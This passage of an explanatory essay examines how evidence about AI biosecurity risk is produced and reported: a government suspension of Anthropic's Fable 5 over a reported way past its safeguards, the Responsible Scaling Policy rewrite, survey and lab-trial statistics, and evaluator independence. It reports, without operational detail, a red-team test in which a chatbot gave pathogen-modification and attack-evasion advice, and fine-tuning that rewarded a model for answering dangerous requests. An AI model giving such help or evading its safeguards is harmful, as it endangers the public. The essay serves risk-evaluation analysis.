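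The government gave few public reasons. Its letter cited national security but no specific concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that officials told the company they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was still unclear which changes had met the department's concerns.

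Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the reported weakness was narrow and that other companies' public models already had the capabilities it exposed in Fable 5. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general way past them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

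If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the reported weakness added almost no risk, because anyone who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from other models. But the comparison covers only what one report demonstrated. Officials may have feared that a narrow weakness would lead to a broader one, or may have known something they did not share. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but this is the company's account of CAISI's findings.

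Politics makes the government's motives harder to judge. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, so some observers saw the later order as punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or came from an extreme view of national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its product as a weapon. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

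An order like this is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose officials would issue it half the time if the model posed a serious new danger, and a quarter of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who thought the danger 10% likely should raise that estimate to about 18%. The quick reversal, after a fairly small published change to the safeguards, should undo some of that increase.

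Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the government had applied. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. But it argued that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can prevent such weaknesses completely. People who agree on how serious this weakness was could still disagree about the order if some accept less risk than others.

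### A changed belief or a changed tolerance

The last section's rule is to act when p > F / (F + M), where p is the probability of a danger, F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from missing a real danger. Test results mainly change p. Competition, politics and the price of safeguards change F and M, so a developer can become less willing to pause even as it comes to think a danger is more likely.

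Anthropic, for example, dropped a commitment to pause training when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, protecting model weights against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on overall risk.

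Anthropic justified the change partly by writing that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though these tests did not prove that the risk was high either. It did not argue that the danger had fallen, and if anything the probability of catastrophe had risen. Its other reasons were that governments had been slow to act and that one company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. According to Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

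The decision could still change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that missing a real danger is at first 19 times as bad as a needless pause. Anthropic then comes to believe that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead, which makes a needless pause five times as bad as before. It may also believe that its pause would prevent only half of the harm, because rivals would cause the other half anyway.

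| Belief about rivals | F | M | Pause if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would pause too | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| They would take the lead | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| They would take the lead and cause half the harm anyway | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |

A company whose estimate rose from 10% to 20% would have paused under the first set of beliefs and continued under the second or third. The second and third rows depend on claims about rivals that capability tests cannot check. A company that wants to keep selling its models also has a reason to believe those claims.

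The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard the rewrite as a broken promise, and that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public pledge to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without adding any new reporting.

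Defenders of the rewrite reply that the pledge was weaker than it looked. From its second version, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic has also kept the safeguards it already had. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive, because they think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it won't fulfill.

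The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could have triggered a pause or very expensive safeguards. Any strict rule a company applies to itself can make its published findings less honest in this way. Removing the penalty should make it easier for Anthropic to be candid. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of most reports, and it must get outside review only in narrow circumstances.

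A company can also change how much risk it accepts by redefining a threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, the next threshold for AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 replaced this with a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic had updated that threshold too, in August, by the time METR's researchers found a doubled pace inside the company in November 2026, which sounds close to the version 3.0 definition. The newer definition may be better, but each change makes it harder to tell whether a model has stayed below the threshold because of its abilities or because of the wording.

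According to thezvi, many people expected after the rewrite that Anthropic would do nothing for safety that interfered much with its business. The November delay is some evidence against this, because Anthropic postponed its next models when no pledge required it to. The evidence is limited, though, because investors apparently did not expect six weeks to cost the company much. HuffPost Greece reports that Anthropic's shares rose 8% around the announcement. A longer delay that let a competitor overtake it would show much more about how far its tolerance for risk has changed.

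## How should these findings be reported?

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test. This difference can be correctly described as a fivefold increase, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or a drop from 99.7% to 98.5% in the chance of a year without such an epidemic. Someone who reads only the first description will probably be more alarmed than someone who reads only the last.

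### Five times more likely than what?

A ratio alone doesn't show how large a risk is, because a fivefold rise could take it from one in a million to five in a million or from 10% to 50%. A difference alone can sound misleadingly small. Each epidemic in the survey would kill more than 100,000 people, so an extra 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Giving both percentages lets readers work out the ratio and the difference themselves.

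Reporters also need to say whether a multiple refers to test performance or to risk. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed thought that a fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success would go with little more than a doubling of outbreak risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

TIME ran its story on the 2025 survey under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The article began by comparing the risk with that of a year earlier, but the experts had compared two versions of 2028, one of them with AI that had passed the test. Most of them expected no AI to pass until after 2030, so they were not describing the AI of 2025. The headline's claim about today's AI came from combining their answers with a test result that SecureBio published later.

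Further down, the article was more careful: it gave both percentages and the condition, warned that forecasts of very rare events are unreliable, and reported that the Institute planned to survey the same experts again. It did not mention the threshold of 100,000 deaths or how much the experts disagreed. The Institute's own summary gives the baseline, the new estimate and the condition in one sentence. A headline could do the same, for example "Experts put yearly epidemic risk at 1.5% if AI matches top virologists, 0.3% otherwise". The word "otherwise" is slightly wrong, because the 0.3% was an overall estimate that already allowed for some chance of AI matching top virologists.

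### Headlines about the laboratory trial

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 5.2% of participants with access to models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. This was a difference of one person, but it could be reported as models making success 21% less likely.

Quantum Zeitgeist's headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, omits the 55% success rate of novices without models, so a reader may attribute all 69% to AI. The article does report that models brought no significant overall improvement. Active Site's own summary is more balanced because it leads with the lack of a significant advantage on the main measure, then describes a "positive trend" on smaller steps.

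Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gave the numbers of people who succeeded, four and five, and quoted two of the researchers. Joe Torres thought the result should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti warned against dismissing the fact that any novices succeeded. But the article did not explain that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate, so readers could easily take "no significant uplift" to mean no uplift.

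In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. Their findings make the date of the models even more important. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the right DNA for the cloning task. Only 12 of them (21%) then made the correct plasmids, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

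The participants who chose correctly may also have been more able, so better advice might not have helped the rest as much. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The summary "AI does not help novices in the laboratory" was therefore always too broad, and it has become less accurate over time.

| A summary should give | 2025 forecast | Laboratory trial |
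|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% a year | 6.6% success with the internet alone |
| New figure | 1.5% a year | 5.2% success with models |
| Range | How far individual experts disagreed | 0.69 to 2.35 times the success rate without models |
| Condition | AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | Novices have eight weeks in an equipped laboratory |
| Date | Survey of December 2024 to February 2025, about 2028 | Models of mid-2025 |

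The range for a forecast needs particular care. The Institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval for the median, which describes how precisely the survey measured the middle answer. In a large enough survey, that interval would be narrow even if the experts' answers differed by a factor of 200.

### Information hazards

An information hazard is harm that could result from publishing true information. An attacker could learn a method from a report on a dangerous capability, or the report could draw attention to an approach that few people had considered.

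Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* describes a case reported by the New York Times. An AI company hired David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, to test a chatbot before its release. He said the chatbot explained how to modify a pathogen and use it in an attack, including ways to avoid being caught. He would not name the pathogen or the company, in case someone tried the attack. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but without them outsiders can't tell whether the advice would have worked or how much of it was available elsewhere. They also can't check Relman's view that the company's later fixes were insufficient.

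Wallace and colleagues published more about gpt-oss. They described their methods only in general terms, such as rewarding the model for answering dangerous requests, and argued that the benefits of openness outweighed the small amount of help this gave attackers. They kept the enhanced weights private, so other researchers can't test whether the enhanced model would have performed better with better tools. Researchers can repeat the experiment because the original weights are public, but few groups could match OpenAI's training methods or the budget it assumed for an attacker.

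Sometimes researchers can't safely or legally collect the most direct evidence. A Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences for dangerous pathogens to show that such sequences could get past the screening used by DNA suppliers. The team never made any of them to test whether they worked. According to the Hindustan Times, the researchers had been warned that doing so might look like developing biological weapons.

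In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest a compromise for details too dangerous to publish, such as a pathogen's name or the test questions. The developer would show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in its report. This would give readers some assurance without revealing the details.

Hiding a pass mark is harder to justify. Knowing what score counts as "High" in OpenAI's framework would not help anyone grow a virus. It might tempt a developer to train a model to score just below the pass mark, but the developer already knows what the pass mark is. Participant counts, confidence intervals and model versions are also usually safe to publish.

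### Who controls the text?

Readers can place little weight on an independent body's statement if the developer can edit it. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a passage from its gpt-oss review that compared the published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded when asked for clear criteria for the High level. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some of the evidence on the point where METR remained dissatisfied.

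Reviewers face the same problem with larger investigations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face intrusion. The reviewers also edited the report's structure and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting reviewers in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

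In September 2026, Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' sources, as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic said this wasn't true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it seeks only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

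The companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator who works inside one laboratory could later work for a rival. But a trade secret can also be important evidence about risk. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

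Government institutes vary too much to serve as a single alternative. The UK's AISI publishes how many attempts a model made, how much computing it used and what the test left out, and it disclosed the set-up error in its Zero Energy range. It still needs a developer's cooperation to test a closed model with the safeguards off. At a meeting with a few companies, US officials said they would not publish the framework for voluntary government reviews, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Some in the industry feared that companies that weren't there would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. An agency can have good reasons to keep a test secret, but it should usually be able to publish the rules for taking part.

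### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria. Some are alternatives, for example for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Among other things, a developer should report:

- which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent
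- an example question and answer
- the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test
- how the testers brought out the model's best performance
- the uncertainty in the scores, and how well people do on the same test
- what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist.

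| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long questions on biological threats | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly met the criterion, so developers could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation or a specific result that would overturn its conclusion.

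These omissions can change what a reader concludes. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct choice per question. In SecureBio's harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. A comparison with human experts showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others, although the experts took the harder format of the virology test.

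All three reports came out before STREAM, so Reed and colleagues measured existing practice rather than compliance with the standard. They also helped write the standard, and deciding whether a report meets it takes some judgment. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people assess most tests separately and by inviting the companies to object. They chose these reports because the documentation was unusually detailed, so typical reporting in 2025 was probably worse.

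A developer can meet every criterion and still run a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations in general, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete paperwork as proof of careful testing. A complete report doesn't make a trial with eight people per group any stronger, but it lets readers see how small the trial was.

### Registering thresholds and forecasts in advance

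A complete report also can't show which tests a developer ran and left out. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tried several versions of a model to get a good score on general benchmarks, and worry that the same could happen with safety tests.

The worked example from the first section shows how much this could matter. Its test missed a dangerous model 20% of the time, and one negative result cut the probability of large uplift from 20% to 6.7%. Suppose a developer runs five independent versions of that test and reports only one that came out negative. A dangerous model would give at least one negative result 67% of the time:

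1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A harmless model would almost always give one too. A reader who knew about the selection should lower the probability only to about 14%, but a reader who didn't would lower it to 6.7%.

Pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before they see any results, prevents this if outsiders can see the record. METR would ideally like developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same for each new model. Because new tests appear, METR suggests that developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they share each update before running a test that uses it. OpenAI says it has internal pre-registered thresholds, but this offers much less assurance because nobody outside the company can check when it set them.

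Forecasters can also register in advance how they would react to possible results. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their panel how different outcomes would change its estimates of outbreak risk. This makes it harder to dismiss a trial as uninformative after seeing an unwelcome result.

### What the law requires

According to the law firm ZwillGen, *California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and whether outside evaluators took part whenever they release a new frontier model or substantially change an existing one. A system card can satisfy the requirement, and developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A fairly short summary could probably comply while omitting much of what STREAM recommends.

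Some information goes only to the state. Developers must send it updates on the risk from their internal use of their models, by default every three months (Morrison Foerster, 2025). They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's public-records law does not cover the incident reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so the public may never see them.

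In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice or by other suitable methods. Those that sign the code must give their risk-management frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas California requires large developers to publish theirs (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The European rules took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

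Publishing a framework lets outsiders compare it with what the developer does. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the group had misread it. OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that combined high hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, which this model had not shown. OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it released with the model. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the clarification would have been more convincing if it had come before the decision to release the model.

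### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that calls its model dangerous also implies that the model is powerful. Peter Girnus has criticized Anthropic for describing its product as a weapon, and other security researchers say it published too little proof of the GTG-1002 campaign.

Anthropic has said of its biological precautions that "our aim is not alarmism", and it has accepted blocked customers and delayed releases as a result of them. When Relman described his chatbot session, both Anthropic and OpenAI played it down. Alex Sanderford of Anthropic said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. OpenAI argued that such expert testing does not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm.

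The replies to Relman's story don't settle the question of motive. A company that only wanted to spread fear would have welcomed the story. But a company may want people to think its models are powerful and also to trust the ones it sells, so it would issue its own warnings and play down other people's.

A developer's warning can be true even if it is also good publicity, so asking who has checked it is more useful than asking about the motive. AISI ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview and found that the model could complete long attacks on undefended networks, which supports Anthropic's warning about hacking whatever the company's motive. In biology, much of the evidence on the newest models comes from developers' own trials, so their motives are a stronger reason for scepticism there.

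### Is the reassurance oversold?

Developers have at least as strong a reason to exaggerate safety. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They argue for openness before something similar happens in AI.

People can oversell findings without being deceptive. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on the idea that attackers lack laboratory experience, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio develops biology tests for AI, so it too benefits if people take the risk seriously.

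The laboratory trial partly supports the people they criticise, since more than nine in ten novices failed. But the reanalysis traced some of those failures to bad advice from the models. Fewer novices will fail as that advice improves, even if their laboratory skills do not.

### One finding, written out

A short report of the laboratory trial could read like this:

> **AI models from mid-2025 gave beginners no clear help with virus laboratory work**
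>
> In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to complete three tasks involved in making a virus, using harmless materials. Of the 76 people who had only the internet, five completed all three tasks (6.6%). Of the 77 who could also use leading AI models, some with their safeguards against biological misuse removed, four did (5.2%). So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. In an analysis they added after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that success with models was between 0.69 and 2.35 times as likely as without them. The trial does provide strong evidence that these models would not have enabled a quarter of such beginners to complete the tasks. The result applies only to models available in mid-2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues,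 at SecureBio and RAND, later found that newer models avoid several of the errors that misled participants. The trial did not test trained biologists, or whether an attacker could obtain materials and escape detection. Parry and colleagues asked 65 forecasters, before and after they saw the result, how likely a very large human-caused outbreak was in 2028, meaning an accidental or deliberate one that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%; 26 forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. They had also seen one another's forecasts, which may explain part of the change. The median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it.
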